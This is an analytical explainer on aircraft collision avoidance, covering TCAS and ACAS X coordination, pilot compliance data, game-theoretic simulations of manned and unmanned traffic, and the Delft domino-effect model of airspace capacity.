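If both aircraft have an avoidance system, each could choose a manoeuvre that cancels the other's, such as both climbing. TCAS and ACAS X prevent this by letting the aircraft with the lower transponder number, which is unique to each aircraft, choose first. That aircraft then sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other picks from the remaining options. In ACAS X, the receiving aircraft's system adds a large penalty to every advisory that would violate the message.

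Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn the same way, such as to the right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination of turns is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second precomputed table to choose the message.

Coordination works only if both pilots follow their systems' instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, errors at the air traffic control centre left a DHL cargo jet and a Russian passenger jet on a collision course at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, Germany. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that the controller told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.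 The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 35 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

TCAS can reverse an advisory, and a reversal might have saved both aircraft. Only the Russian aircraft's unit could start one, because that aircraft had the lower transponder number. Its projections were based on the crew climbing as instructed, so they showed enough separation until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL aircraft priority would probably not have helped either, because the software blocked reversals between aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically, and these two stayed that close throughout.

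European monitoring found ten events of this type, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, estimated that they happened more than fifty times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years. Version 7.1 of TCAS checks whether the aircraft is following its advisory, and it drops the 100-foot rule. Vertical separation increased in 92 per cent of the simulated encounters affected by these changes. The overall risk ratio fell only slightly, from 9.85 to 9.61 per cent with one pilot ignoring the advisory. Crews are now told to follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's instruction.

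### What pilots do with an advisory

Kuchar and Drumm analysed radar data from the Boston area from June 2005 to January 2006 to see how pilots responded to TCAS climb advisories. In 13 per cent of cases the pilot responded as the system's designers assumed, beginning to climb within five seconds and reaching 1,500 feet per minute. In 63 per cent the pilot moved in the right direction but more slowly or less steeply, and in the other 24 per cent the aircraft went the wrong way. Many writers on drone integration repeat the 13 per cent figure as the share of pilots who respond to TCAS as assumed, although it covers climb advisories only. Musavi (2017), for example, uses it in *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* to argue for simulating pilots as agents who anticipate each other.

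So about three quarters of the pilots did respond in the right direction, and some of the rest had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. Boston's controllers often let pilots keep their own distance by sight, which triggers advisories between aircraft that are in no danger. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, later studied 80,955 encounters from radars around the United States. They counted a response as compliant if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much looser test. By that definition, 56 per cent of pilots complied, or 62 per cent outside approaches to parallel runways.

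Pilots complied least when the advisory contradicted what they were already doing. On parallel approaches, where an order to climb usually means abandoning the landing, pilots complied with only 7 per cent of advisories that reversed the aircraft's vertical movement. Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million encounters twice, once with a response rate that varied from encounter to encounter and once with the same average rate everywhere. The simulation with the average rate gave a lower collision risk. A risk ratio that assumes standard responses is therefore a best case, and correcting it with an average compliance rate still leaves it too low.

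An unmanned aircraft could avoid this problem by responding automatically. If a remote pilot has to respond, the radio link adds delay. In simulations of TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, the risk ratio rose sharply once the delay passed 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With long enough delays, a collision could be more likely with TCAS than without it, because the aircraft were already moving differently by the time its corrections arrived.

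### Adding a third aircraft

The American radar data contained 3,803 encounters in which one aircraft met at least two others within ten seconds, about 1 per cent of the total. More than 95 per cent of these involved exactly three aircraft, and one involved seven. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009), in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, had too few examples to build a full model of three-aircraft encounters. Instead they sampled an ordinary two-aircraft encounter, kept the first aircraft's movements fixed, and sampled a third aircraft that would plausibly meet the first at the same time.

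They simulated a million such encounters. Only the first aircraft had TCAS, and its pilot always responded as assumed. In 253,720 of the encounters, the software had to deal with both threats at once, and the results below are for those.

| Near mid-air collisions | Single-threat encounters | Multi-threat encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by TCAS | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved | 316 | 700 |
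| Induced | 203 | 1,055 |

The prevented and unresolved cases add up to 40,027 in both columns, so the number of near mid-air collisions without TCAS was the same. The extra failures seem to come from having to avoid two aircraft at once, not from the added chance of a close pass with a third aircraft, which was why Billingsley and colleagues expected more failures. In one example, TCAS told the pilot to descend away from the first aircraft, then to stop descending when it detected another below. The pilot missed the first aircraft but had a near mid-air collision with the second.

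The risk ratio for these encounters was 13.33 per cent. It would have been 2.72 per cent if TCAS could have dealt with each threat separately, which is physically impossible, and 71.77 per cent if it had responded to only one of them. The software for multiple threats clearly helps, but meeting two aircraft together still carries about five times the risk of meeting each alone. ACAS X uses a simpler rule. It finds the worst expected result of each manoeuvre across all the intruders, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. With one intruder equally close on each side, it may recommend no turn.

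These tests still do not represent dense traffic in which every aircraft reacts, because the two intruders never tried to avoid anyone. Espindle and colleagues used more realistic traffic. They replayed encounters recorded near Boston, including the other aircraft in the area, to see whether a changed advisory would push an aircraft towards a third. The changed advisories did not trigger any new ones, but the team could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded cases. If encounters happened independently of each other, the share involving several aircraft would rise roughly in proportion to density, from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent in traffic ten times as dense.

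### From the risk ratio to the total risk

The risk ratio describes what happens after an encounter has begun. To get the total risk, analysts multiply it by two other numbers:

near mid-air collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter without the system × risk ratio

In the American data, aircraft had 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, or one every 61 hours. Multiplying this rate by 0.0031, the probability that an encounter becomes a near mid-air collision without TCAS, gives one near mid-air collision every 20,000 flight hours. TCAS, with a risk ratio of 1.59 per cent, reduces this to one every 1.2 million hours. The encounter rate was seven times the European figure, although Espindle and colleagues estimated that American airspace was only about three times as dense. They attribute much of the difference to density and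 to more aircraft flying under visual rules.

If the encounter rate grows in proportion to density, as the gas model predicts, then with a risk ratio of 1.59 per cent, traffic could become about 60 times denser before the risk per flight hour returned to its level without TCAS. This conclusion relies on the formula's implicit assumption that avoidance does not change the encounter rate. Analysts measure the rate from past traffic, and each simulation stops once the two aircraft have passed. If a pilot climbs away from one aircraft and two minutes later meets another, the calculation does not include the second encounter.

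The air taxi simulation that uses a risk ratio of 0.005 counts the near mid-air collisions that happen without ACAS X and multiplies the count by that ratio. It does not simulate ACAS X manoeuvres, which could bring an air taxi close to a third aircraft. Ignoring third aircraft was reasonable for airliners in 2008, when about 99 in 100 encounters involved only two aircraft. It is much less reasonable for dense drone traffic, where simulations have found that manoeuvres create new conflicts. If a system halved the risk in each encounter but doubled the number of encounters, its risk ratio would still be 0.5, but the total risk would be the same as without it.

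## Simulated pilots and unmanned aircraft that anticipate each other

In the encounter tests for TCAS and ACAS X, analysts decide in advance how the other aircraft will behave. Real pilots watch the traffic and act on their guesses about what other aircraft are about to do. When many pilots do this at once, one pilot's manoeuvre can prove another's guess wrong.

Researchers at Bilkent University in Ankara built a simulation in which every pilot decides this way. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airspace Integration* (Musavi, Onural and colleagues, 2016) simulated one autonomous unmanned aircraft flying among 180 manned ones over Colorado, all at the same altitude. *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz, 2018) let the aircraft climb and descend, and put three unmanned aircraft among 188 manned ones. The two studies reached different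 conclusions about which aircraft should move out of the way.

### Levels of reasoning

The method began with Lee and Wolpert's *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), which aimed to predict how pilots respond to a TCAS advisory. It represents an encounter as a network of linked probabilities. Equipment such as TCAS has fixed probabilities, while each pilot has a goal, and the computer searches for the action that best serves it. To make this search deliberately imperfect, the simulated pilot considers a limited number of possible moves and estimates the result of each from a limited number of simulated outcomes. When both numbers are very large, the pilot always finds the best move, and when there is only one candidate move, the pilot acts at random.

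A pilot's best move also depends on what the other pilot does, which depends in turn on what the first pilot does. To avoid this circularity, Lee and Wolpert used level-k reasoning, an idea from experimental economics that ranks people by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 pilot ignores everyone else, which in the Colorado simulations means flying straight towards the destination at constant speed. A level-1 pilot assumes that all the others are level 0 and chooses the best response to them. A level-2 pilot assumes that all the others are level 1, and so on. In laboratory games, people typically behave as if they were between levels 1 and 2. Lee and Wolpert claim only that the method predicts average behaviour well, not that people actually think this way.

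*Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019), a review of the method, gives the example of two people walking towards each other in a corridor. If one keeps walking and the other expects this, the second steps aside and they pass. If each expects the other to keep walking, both step aside and may block each other again.

Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Computing one for 180 pilots who each make a long series of decisions is impractical. Level-k reasoning requires computing only one pilot's behaviour at a time, because everyone else's behaviour has already been computed at the level below. The pilots' assumptions about each other may be wrong, but Albaba and Yildiz count this as a strength, because people who have never dealt with each other do misjudge one another.

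Other researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the method to larger problems. In *Using Game Theoretic Models to Predict Pilot Behavior*, Yildiz, Lee and Brat studied two pilots racing to be ahead in the landing queue. In *Predicting pilot behavior in medium-scale scenarios using game theory and reinforcement learning*, Yildiz, Agogino and Brat (2014) simulated 50 pilots who jumped between grid intersections and could see other aircraft only at those intersections. The Colorado simulation had no grid, and its aircraft moved continuously.

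### The Colorado traffic

Musavi and colleagues took the positions, speeds and headings of aircraft over a 600 by 300 kilometre area of Colorado on 11 March 2015 from Flightradar24, a website that tracks flights. Their study was two-dimensional, and they moved aircraft from different heights to a single height to represent the heavier traffic that American planners expected. The resulting airspace is extremely crowded. If nobody manoeuvred and the manned aircraft averaged 400 knots, the gas model would give the unmanned aircraft about 16 losses of separation an hour, with a minimum separation of 5 nautical miles.

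Manned aircraft fly at constant speeds between 150 and 550 knots. The pilot repeatedly chooses to turn 45 degrees left, turn 45 degrees right or fly straight, with decisions about 20 seconds apart on average during training. All aircraft broadcast their positions by ADS-B, but a pilot cannot keep track of 180 others, so each pilot in the two-dimensional study has a pie-shaped field of view that reaches 5 miles and has six regions, three within 1 mile and three beyond.

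For each region, the pilot knows whether another aircraft is heading into it and roughly from which direction. The pilot also knows which turn leads back to the planned route, which one leads most directly to the destination, and which action he or she took last. Each of the six regions has five possible states and each of the other three facts has three, which gives 5⁶ × 3³, or 421,875, possible situations. Because each region holds only one value, the pilot can't distinguish two aircraft heading into the same region from one.

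The pilot's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time:

reward = −w₁C − w₂S − w₃A + w₄D − w₅P − w₆E

C is the number of aircraft within 500 feet, and S is the number within 5 miles. A is 1 if the pilot is getting closer to another aircraft and 0 otherwise. D is progress towards the destination, P is drift away from the planned route, and E is 1 if the pilot makes a new manoeuvre. The weights, w₁ to w₆, set how much each term matters. The first three terms represent safety and the last three represent efficiency.

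### How a simulated pilot learns

The pilots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that earn more reward. To create a level-1 pilot, the computer fills the airspace with level-0 pilots, who all fly straight, and trains one learner among them. In each situation, it updates the learner's probability of choosing each action:

new probability = (1 − ε) × old probability + ε × b

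b is 1 for the action that looks best so far and 0 for the others, and ε sets how quickly the learner changes. When the probabilities settle, the learner is a level-1 pilot. The computer then trains a new learner in airspace filled with level-1 pilots to produce a level-2 pilot. Training produces a table of action probabilities, so two pilots at the same level may act differently in the same situation. The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, so the learner may settle on behavior that is good but not the best available.

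In three dimensions a pilot can also pitch the nose 10 degrees up or down, and the number of situations becomes too large for a table. Albaba and Yildiz calculate that the table would need 6.6 billion rows and 800 gigabytes of memory, compared with 54 megabytes in two dimensions. Musavi and colleagues instead used a neural network to estimate the value of each action in the three-dimensional study.

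In all the Colorado simulations, 10 per cent of pilots are at level 0, 60 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, scattered at random. These proportions come from laboratory games with players who were not necessarily pilots.

The unmanned aircraft flies between set waypoints at 340 knots, like a Global Hawk, and does no such reasoning. Its avoidance software projects its own path and those of other aircraft forward in straight lines, and changes its velocity if it predicts that another aircraft will come too close. If it predicts several conflicts, it responds to the earliest. Musavi and colleagues tested two published algorithms, which they call SAA1 and SAA2 (for "sense and avoid"). The pilot of a manned aircraft expects the unmanned aircraft to behave like a pilot one reasoning level below their own.

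### When caution adds to the risk

How careful should each pilot be? Musavi and colleagues varied the ratio r of the safety weights to the efficiency weights in the two-dimensional simulation:

r = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / (w₄ + w₅ + w₆)

A pilot with a high r will fly a long way off the planned route to keep clear of others.

Musavi and colleagues simulated 5,000 encounters between one manned and one unmanned aircraft with no other traffic, repeating them 1,000 times for each value of r. Losses of separation fell steadily as caution (r) increased. In the Colorado traffic, losses of separation between the unmanned and manned aircraft fell only up to a certain value of r. Above that value, they rose, and all aircraft strayed further from their routes. The team attributes the rise to pilots overreacting, swerving so far to avoid a possible conflict that they disturb the traffic around them.

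This is the clearest case so far of a manoeuvre that looks good between two aircraft but does harm among many. The mechanism is plausible, but the way the pilots learn probably makes the effect stronger. A level-1 pilot trains in traffic where nobody else turns, so a wide swerve brings it near other aircraft only if it flies towards them. In the full simulation, 60 per cent of pilots have trained this way, and they all swerve at once. Level-2 pilots train among swerving level-1 pilots, so a population with more level-2 pilots might overreact less. Musavi and colleagues used the same 10/60/30 mix throughout, so the effect of changing it is unknown.

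The pilots also cannot make small corrections, because their smallest turn is 45 degrees. A pilot who could turn by 10 degrees might be able to respond to a distant conflict without disturbing anyone. The value of r at which caution starts to do harm therefore depends on this model and its pilots, and there is no reason to expect the same value in real traffic.

The avoidance software can also maneuver more than necessary. Musavi and colleagues varied the distance within which it considered other aircraft and its look-ahead time, which is how far into the future it projects their paths. With SAA1, increasing either one generally reduced losses of separation up to a point, beyond which the unmanned aircraft made unnecessary detours that disturbed others, and there was no further improvement. With SAA2, look-ahead time made little difference, but considering more distant aircraft kept reducing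 losses of separation. SAA1 still generally had fewer losses of separation, but its detours were longer. When the unmanned aircraft strayed more, the manned aircraft strayed less, because the unmanned aircraft was resolving most of the conflicts.

Adding more unmanned aircraft, all with SAA1, led to more losses of separation, longer detours and longer flights, but traffic did not suddenly break down at any density. The increase in losses of separation is weak evidence of harm from interaction. The count includes only losses between unmanned and manned aircraft, which would grow in proportion to the number of unmanned aircraft even if no aircraft reacted to another. A rise in losses per unmanned aircraft would be better evidence.

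### Who should move out of the way

Both studies compared three arrangements. In the first, only the manned aircraft manoeuvre, and the unmanned aircraft fly on with their avoidance software switched off. In the second, only the unmanned aircraft manoeuvre, and every manned aircraft holds its course. In the third, all the aircraft manoeuvre.

| | Two-dimensional study | Three-dimensional study |
|---|---|---|
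| Manned aircraft | 180, at one height | 188, at heights up to 45,000 feet |
| Unmanned aircraft | 1 | 3 |
| Pilots' reasoning level | Fixed | Can change during a conflict |
| Fewest losses of separation | When only the unmanned aircraft manoeuvres | When everyone manoeuvres |
| Manned aircraft stray more | When everyone manoeuvres than when only they do | When only they manoeuvre than when everyone does |

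These results held for both avoidance algorithms. Musavi and colleagues do not explain why the studies disagree, but the set-ups suggest several reasons.

Predictions are more accurate when only one side manoeuvres. If all manned aircraft hold their course, the software's straight-line projections are exactly right. If the pilots also manoeuvre, the projections are wrong whenever a pilot turns, and the pilots' guesses about the unmanned aircraft are sometimes wrong. Musavi and colleagues say these wrong guesses made manned aircraft stray further when everyone manoeuvred in the two-dimensional study. In the three-dimensional study, pilots could correct a wrong guess by changing their reasoning level, and could climb or descend as well as turn, so manoeuvring on both sides may have done less harm.

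The three-dimensional traffic was also much thinner. If nobody manoeuvres and the traffic is spread evenly over 45,000 feet, the gas model predicts that each unmanned aircraft would lose separation with manned aircraft about 0.7 times an hour. If all the aircraft flew within the 12,000-foot band that airliners use, the rate would be about 2.7, still far below the 16 in the two-dimensional study. In thin traffic, a pilot who turns is less likely to come too close to another aircraft, so shared responsibility has less of a downside.

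The most important difference may be what the studies counted. The two-dimensional study counted only losses of separation between unmanned and manned aircraft. When every manned aircraft holds its course, manned aircraft also stop avoiding each other. At that density, the gas model predicts roughly 1,500 losses of separation an hour between manned aircraft, which the study would not have counted. In the text of the three-dimensional study, Musavi and colleagues describe a count that covers all aircraft, which would be much higher when manned aircraft hold course. However, they label the graph as covering only losses between manned and unmanned aircraft. If the label is right, both studies counted the same thing, and the counts do not explain the disagreement.

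Both studies probably make the unmanned aircraft too good at avoiding others. In the model, it completes 63 per cent of any change in velocity within one second, while a manned aircraft takes ten seconds to complete the same share of a turn. At 340 knots, the unmanned aircraft would start a 10-degree turn with a sideways acceleration of about 3 g, and a 45-degree turn with about 14 g. No long-winged surveillance aircraft could turn this hard. A more sluggish unmanned aircraft would do worse when it has to resolve every conflict alone.

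The evidence is therefore too limited to show who should give way in real traffic. Requiring only unmanned aircraft to manoeuvre also assumes that pilots of manned aircraft will hold their course as another aircraft closes in, which many would not do.

### When two pilots make the same guess

Before running the full three-dimensional simulation, Musavi and colleagues tested pairs of manned aircraft in 5,000 random encounters. Each pilot could foresee a conflict up to 20 seconds before a loss of separation and made a decision every five seconds. A loss of separation meant coming within 5 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

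When one pilot was exactly one level above the other, and so correctly anticipated the other's behaviour, 96.6 per cent of encounters ended in a loss of separation if the pilots could see only 5 miles. At that range, the other aircraft was already at the minimum distance when it came into view. With a 10-mile view, the figure fell to 11.9 per cent. Most of these losses, amounting to 9.8 per cent of all encounters, started from positions in which no manoeuvre could have kept the aircraft apart.

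When both pilots were at the same level, each wrongly guessed what the other would do, and 41.2 per cent of encounters ended in a loss of separation even with a 10-mile view. In one of these encounters, described by Musavi, two approaching aircraft would pass 0.54 miles apart horizontally and 1,000 feet apart vertically if neither manoeuvred, which just meets the vertical minimum. Two level-1 pilots instead turn towards each other and pass at 0.5 miles and 991 feet, so their manoeuvres cause a loss of separation by 9 feet. If the other pilot is at level 0 and flies straight, the same level-1 pilot passes with 2.7 miles and 1,825 feet to spare.

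The gap between 11.9 and 41.2 per cent probably overstates the effect of wrong guesses. Musavi and colleagues give a rate of 11.1 per cent for encounters that the pilots could have resolved. If this is part of the 41.2 per cent, the other 30.1 per cent were unresolvable, about three times the share among pilots who were one level apart. Whether an encounter can be resolved should depend on where the aircraft start, not on how the pilots reason, so the two groups may not have faced equally hard encounters. Among resolvable encounters, the rates are 2.1 and 11.1 per cent, still a fivefold difference.

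If two pilots meet at random in the 10/60/30 mix, there is a 45 per cent chance that both are at level 1 or both at level 2, and a 48 per cent chance that they are one level apart. Wrong guesses would therefore be about as common as right ones in the two-dimensional study, where levels never change.

In the three-dimensional study, a pilot who detects a conflict acts according to their current level, then checks whether the conflict remains. If it does, the pilot switches between levels 1 and 2 with a probability of 50 per cent. Switching is random because two level-1 pilots would both move to level 2 if they always switched, and would guess wrongly again. With this rule, losses of separation in resolvable encounters fell from 11.1 to 2.6 per cent, close to the 2.1 per cent for pilots who guessed correctly from the start.

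This figure came from an easier rule than the one described above. Musavi notes that the simulations picked one of the two pilots at random to switch. Exactly one pilot therefore changed level each time, whereas two pilots who each toss a coin will do the same thing half the time and have to try again. With only 20 seconds of warning, a few failed attempts could use up the time. Real pilots could avoid this if a system told them which one should switch, as TCAS does by comparing transponder numbers. Without such a system, the improvement would probably be smaller.

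A similar problem can arise when remote pilots follow guidance from real avoidance systems. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, studied ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, and found that two remotely piloted aircraft can swing back and forth without passing each other. Whether this happens depends on the geometry of the encounter and on how the analyst models the remote pilots. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing such systems with a wide range of pilot models and adding guidance that returns an aircraft to its route without starting a new conflict.

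### How well the simulated pilots match real ones

Nobody has data on real traffic that mixes autonomous aircraft and pilots at this density, so Musavi and colleagues compared their simulated pilots with five encounters between manned aircraft from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. From a public sample, they chose encounters in which neither aircraft changed height or speed to resolve the conflict, because their two-dimensional simulated pilots could not do either. In one encounter, the closest approach came after 40 seconds in the Laboratory's version and 42 seconds in theirs, and the minimum distances differed by about 0.05 miles. The pilots' turns were also similar.

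Five encounters are a small sample, and each involves only two aircraft, so they do not test how pilots behave in a crowd. The Laboratory's trajectories also come from a statistical model. Musavi and colleagues chose each pilot's reasoning level, such as level 1 for one and level 0 for the other in the example above, which makes it easier to find a match. They acknowledge that the validation will be incomplete until real data on mixed traffic exist, and they point out that they could then adjust the reward weights to fit those data. Adjusting the weights would help the model describe past traffic, but it would not show that the model can predict traffic it has not been fitted to.

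Albaba and Yildiz tested the same method on a larger scale with drivers. They trained simulated drivers at levels 1 to 3 on a five-lane highway and compared them with recordings of more than 2,000 drivers on a Los Angeles freeway. For each driver, they used a statistical test to find the share of situations in which the real choices differed detectably from the model's. The three levels together matched the drivers better than a model that chose every action with equal probability, and the advantage grew when the researchers excluded situations that a driver had met only once or twice. This is limited evidence that pilots reason at the same levels, because a random model is easy to beat, and drivers follow lanes and can see the cars around them.

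The Colorado simulation is also limited to cruising aircraft that broadcast their positions and whose pilots keep apart without a controller or TCAS, though Musavi and colleagues say that they could add both. The unmanned aircraft is the size of a small airliner, and the minimum distance between aircraft is 5 miles. Small drones in a city would fly slowly, turn quickly and have much smaller minimum distances. Software would make their decisions, so they could all follow the same rules. The Colorado numbers therefore cannot be applied to them.

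Albaba, Musavi and Yıldız published the three-dimensional model in *A 3D game theoretical framework for the evaluation of unmanned aircraft systems* (2021). Since then, researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to train the avoidance software rather than the simulated pilots. A NASA memorandum, *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a way to train and evaluate software that keeps drones apart in flight. In *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft*, a drone learns to avoid light aircraft whose movements are partly random. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for UAS Conflict-Avoidance Maneuvers with Flight-Path Recapture* (2026) describes software that learns from encounters between two aircraft and also returns the drone to its planned path.

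Software that has trained against one aircraft at a time, or against aircraft that ignore it, is much like a level-1 pilot. It has learned the best response to traffic that does not respond, and may do worse when the other aircraft run the same software. Albaba and Yildiz suggest that, instead of only switching between ready-made levels, an aircraft could observe another for a few moments, form its own estimate of how that aircraft behaves, and compute a new response in real time. They note that this would take more computing power than current hardware and software could supply in the time available.

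## Avoidance manoeuvres that create new conflicts

In the Colorado simulations, overcautious pilots added to losses of separation, but Musavi and colleagues did not measure how many new conflicts each manoeuvre creates. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands derived a formula for that number in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation* (2017). It covers traffic in which every aircraft flies straight towards its destination and is responsible for keeping its distance from the others. They calculate a maximum density at which each manoeuvre would create one new conflict on average, so the chain of manoeuvres would never end.

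### The domino effect parameter

The domino effect parameter, D, compares two simulations of the same flights, one in which no aircraft reacts to any other and one in which every aircraft manoeuvres to resolve its conflicts.

D = (conflicts with avoidance / conflicts without avoidance) − 1

If the flights produce 100 conflicts without avoidance and 130 with it, D is 0.3. D is zero if avoidance leaves the number of conflicts unchanged and negative if avoidance reduces it.

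D is a net figure, because an aircraft that turns avoids some of the original conflicts and enters new ones. The 130 conflicts might consist of 60 of the original 100 and 70 new ones. Some of the new ones happen by chance because the aircraft is now somewhere else, and others happen because a manoeuvre pointed it at a third aircraft. *CAMDA* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2018), a later paper from the same group, treats D as the number of secondary conflicts for each primary one, which assumes that the number of primary conflicts stays the same when aircraft manoeuvre.

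Only a simulation can measure D, because real aircraft always try to avoid each other. D also counts predicted conflicts, so a high value means that aircraft are manoeuvring a lot, but not necessarily that they are colliding.

### How one manoeuvre leads to the next

Each aircraft in the Delft model looks for conflicts by straight-line projection, like the avoidance software in the Colorado simulations. It resolves them with the Modified Voltage Potential method (MVP), which works like the repulsion between two like electric charges. MVP finds the moment when the two aircraft would be closest and pushes them apart by just enough to restore the minimum:

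change in velocity = (separation minimum − predicted distance) / time until the closest point

If the minimum separation is 2.5 nautical miles and two aircraft would pass 1 mile apart in five minutes, each needs to shift by 1.5 miles in a twelfth of an hour, so it adds 18 knots away from the other. At 550 knots, that is a turn of 2 degrees at most. Each aircraft calculates its own velocity change, and the two changes are in opposite directions, so the aircraft do not have to exchange messages as TCAS units do. An aircraft with several conflicts adds up the velocity changes, and those from opposite sides can cancel out.

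An aircraft on a steady course searches new airspace only at the far end of its projected path. When it turns, its projected path covers a different strip of airspace, where it may find aircraft that were no threat before. The more often it turns, the more airspace it searches and the more conflicts it finds.

The formula for D follows in a few steps. Call the number of conflicts per mile c, and the length of a flight L. Without avoidance, a flight meets c × L conflicts. With avoidance, each conflict makes the aircraft search an extra k miles. If it meets n conflicts in all, it searches L + n × k miles, so:

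n = c × (L + n × k)

Solving for n gives:

n = c × L / (1 − c × k)

Dividing by c × L, the number without avoidance, and subtracting 1 gives D:

D = 1 / (1 − c × k) − 1

The product c × k is the average number of new conflicts that each manoeuvre creates. The number of conflicts per mile, c, rises in proportion to traffic density, so c × k does too, and it reaches 1 at the maximum density. Below that, c × k is simply the density divided by the maximum, and the formula becomes:

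D = density / (maximum density − density)

When each manoeuvre creates 0.27 new conflicts, 100 original conflicts lead to 27 more, those lead to about 7, those to about 2, and so on until the chain dies out, for a total of about 137. D, the number of extra conflicts per original conflict, is therefore 0.37. At half the maximum density, D is 1, so avoidance doubles the number of conflicts. At 90 per cent of the maximum, D is 9, and at the maximum it is infinite.

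The derivation assumes that avoidance changes neither the number of flights nor the number of conflicts per mile searched. M. R. Jardin's 2005 model, which the Delft team extended, makes the same assumptions, but the second does not hold in dense traffic.

### What sets the maximum density

Setting c × k to 1 gives the maximum:

maximum density = m / (k × S × H)

S is the separation minimum. H depends on how widely the aircraft's headings vary, and m corrects for measuring conflicts over a limited time, here one hour.

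In the baseline case, aircraft fly at 550 knots with a separation minimum of 2.5 nautical miles and a look-ahead time of five minutes. They cover 45.83 nautical miles in that time, and MVP adds an average detour of 0.85 nautical miles, so k is 46.68 nautical miles. Almost all the extra searching therefore comes from looking ahead rather than from the manoeuvre.

The headings are spread over the full circle, so H is 1. An average flight covers 435.5 miles, so the correction m is (1 + 435.5/550) × (1 − 5/120), or 1.72. The maximum is then 1.72 / (46.68 × 2.5), or 0.0147 aircraft per square nautical mile, which is about 147 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, all at the same height.

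| Setting | k (nautical miles) | Maximum density | D at density 40 | D at density 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 2.5 miles, 5 minutes | 46.68 | 147 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| Half the look-ahead time: 2.5 miles, 2.5 minutes | 23.78 | 295 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Double the separation: 5 miles, 5 minutes | 47.55 | 72 | 1.2 | Above the maximum |

Densities in the table are aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. Halving the look-ahead time doubles the maximum density, because each new projection covers half as much airspace and detects half as many conflicts. Many of the conflicts detected by a long projection would never have mattered, because one of the aircraft would have turned for another reason first. Doubling the separation minimum halves the maximum density, because each aircraft then checks a strip of airspace twice as wide.

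Shared headings lower the conflict rate, as they do in the gas model. If α is the range of headings allowed at one height, in radians, then:

H = (2π / α) × (1 − (2 / α) × sin(α / 2))

Limiting aircraft at one height to half the compass lowers H to 0.73 and raises the baseline maximum from 147 to about 202.

Avoidance starts to do more harm than good at a density below the maximum. Every conflict between aircraft that fly straight on ends in a loss of separation, so avoidance helps as long as it prevents more losses than its extra conflicts produce. If it resolves 90 per cent of conflicts, then at a density of 40 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles the aircraft have 1.37 times as many conflicts but lose separation in only a tenth of them, which leaves 14 per cent of the original losses. Under the formula, the losses prevented and the losses added balance when the density equals the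 maximum multiplied by the share of conflicts that avoidance resolves. That density is 132 for a share of 90 per cent and 146 for 99 per cent.

The share probably falls as density rises rather than staying constant, because aircraft in dense traffic have less room to turn, more simultaneous conflicts and more pushes that cancel out. The real break-even density is therefore probably lower than the formula suggests, but neither the formula nor D shows by how much.

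### The model against simulated traffic

Sunil and colleagues tested the model in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator developed at Delft that can handle more than 5,000 aircraft at once. The simulated airspace measured 500 by 500 nautical miles. Aircraft entered and left at 396 points along its edges, flew at one height and one speed, and knew each other's positions perfectly. After resolving a conflict, an aircraft returned to its old speed and heading and flew parallel to its original route.

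The team simulated ten densities, from 1 to 40 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. At the highest density, 1,000 aircraft were in the square at once. For each density, the team generated ten sets of flights and ran each set with and without avoidance under the three settings in the table, for a total of 600 runs. In each run, they let traffic build up for an hour and a half, then counted conflicts for an hour.

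Most parts of the model matched the simulations closely. In the baseline runs, the average extra distance searched per conflict was 46.50 miles, against a predicted 46.68. To check the maximum density, the team fitted a curve of the form above to the simulated values of D and found the density at which D would become infinite. The model agreed well with the fitted curve for the baseline and for the shorter look-ahead time.

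When the separation minimum doubled, the model gave a maximum of 72, about 53 per cent below the fitted value, which must therefore have been about 154. That is higher than the baseline maximum, yet a larger separation minimum cannot make room for more aircraft. The simulated airspace had no traffic outside its edges, and BlueSky deleted any aircraft that crossed them. At high density, MVP spread the traffic out and pushed aircraft over the edge before they could meet further conflicts. Measured D therefore grew too slowly, and the fitted maximum came out too high. When the team used only densities up to 11.7, the model and the fitted curve agreed to within about 5 per cent.

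The assumption about conflicts per mile also did not hold. Across the three settings, aircraft that avoided each other met 22 to 30 per cent more conflicts per mile than the model predicted, mostly because of the higher densities. By itself, this increase would raise D and lower the maximum.

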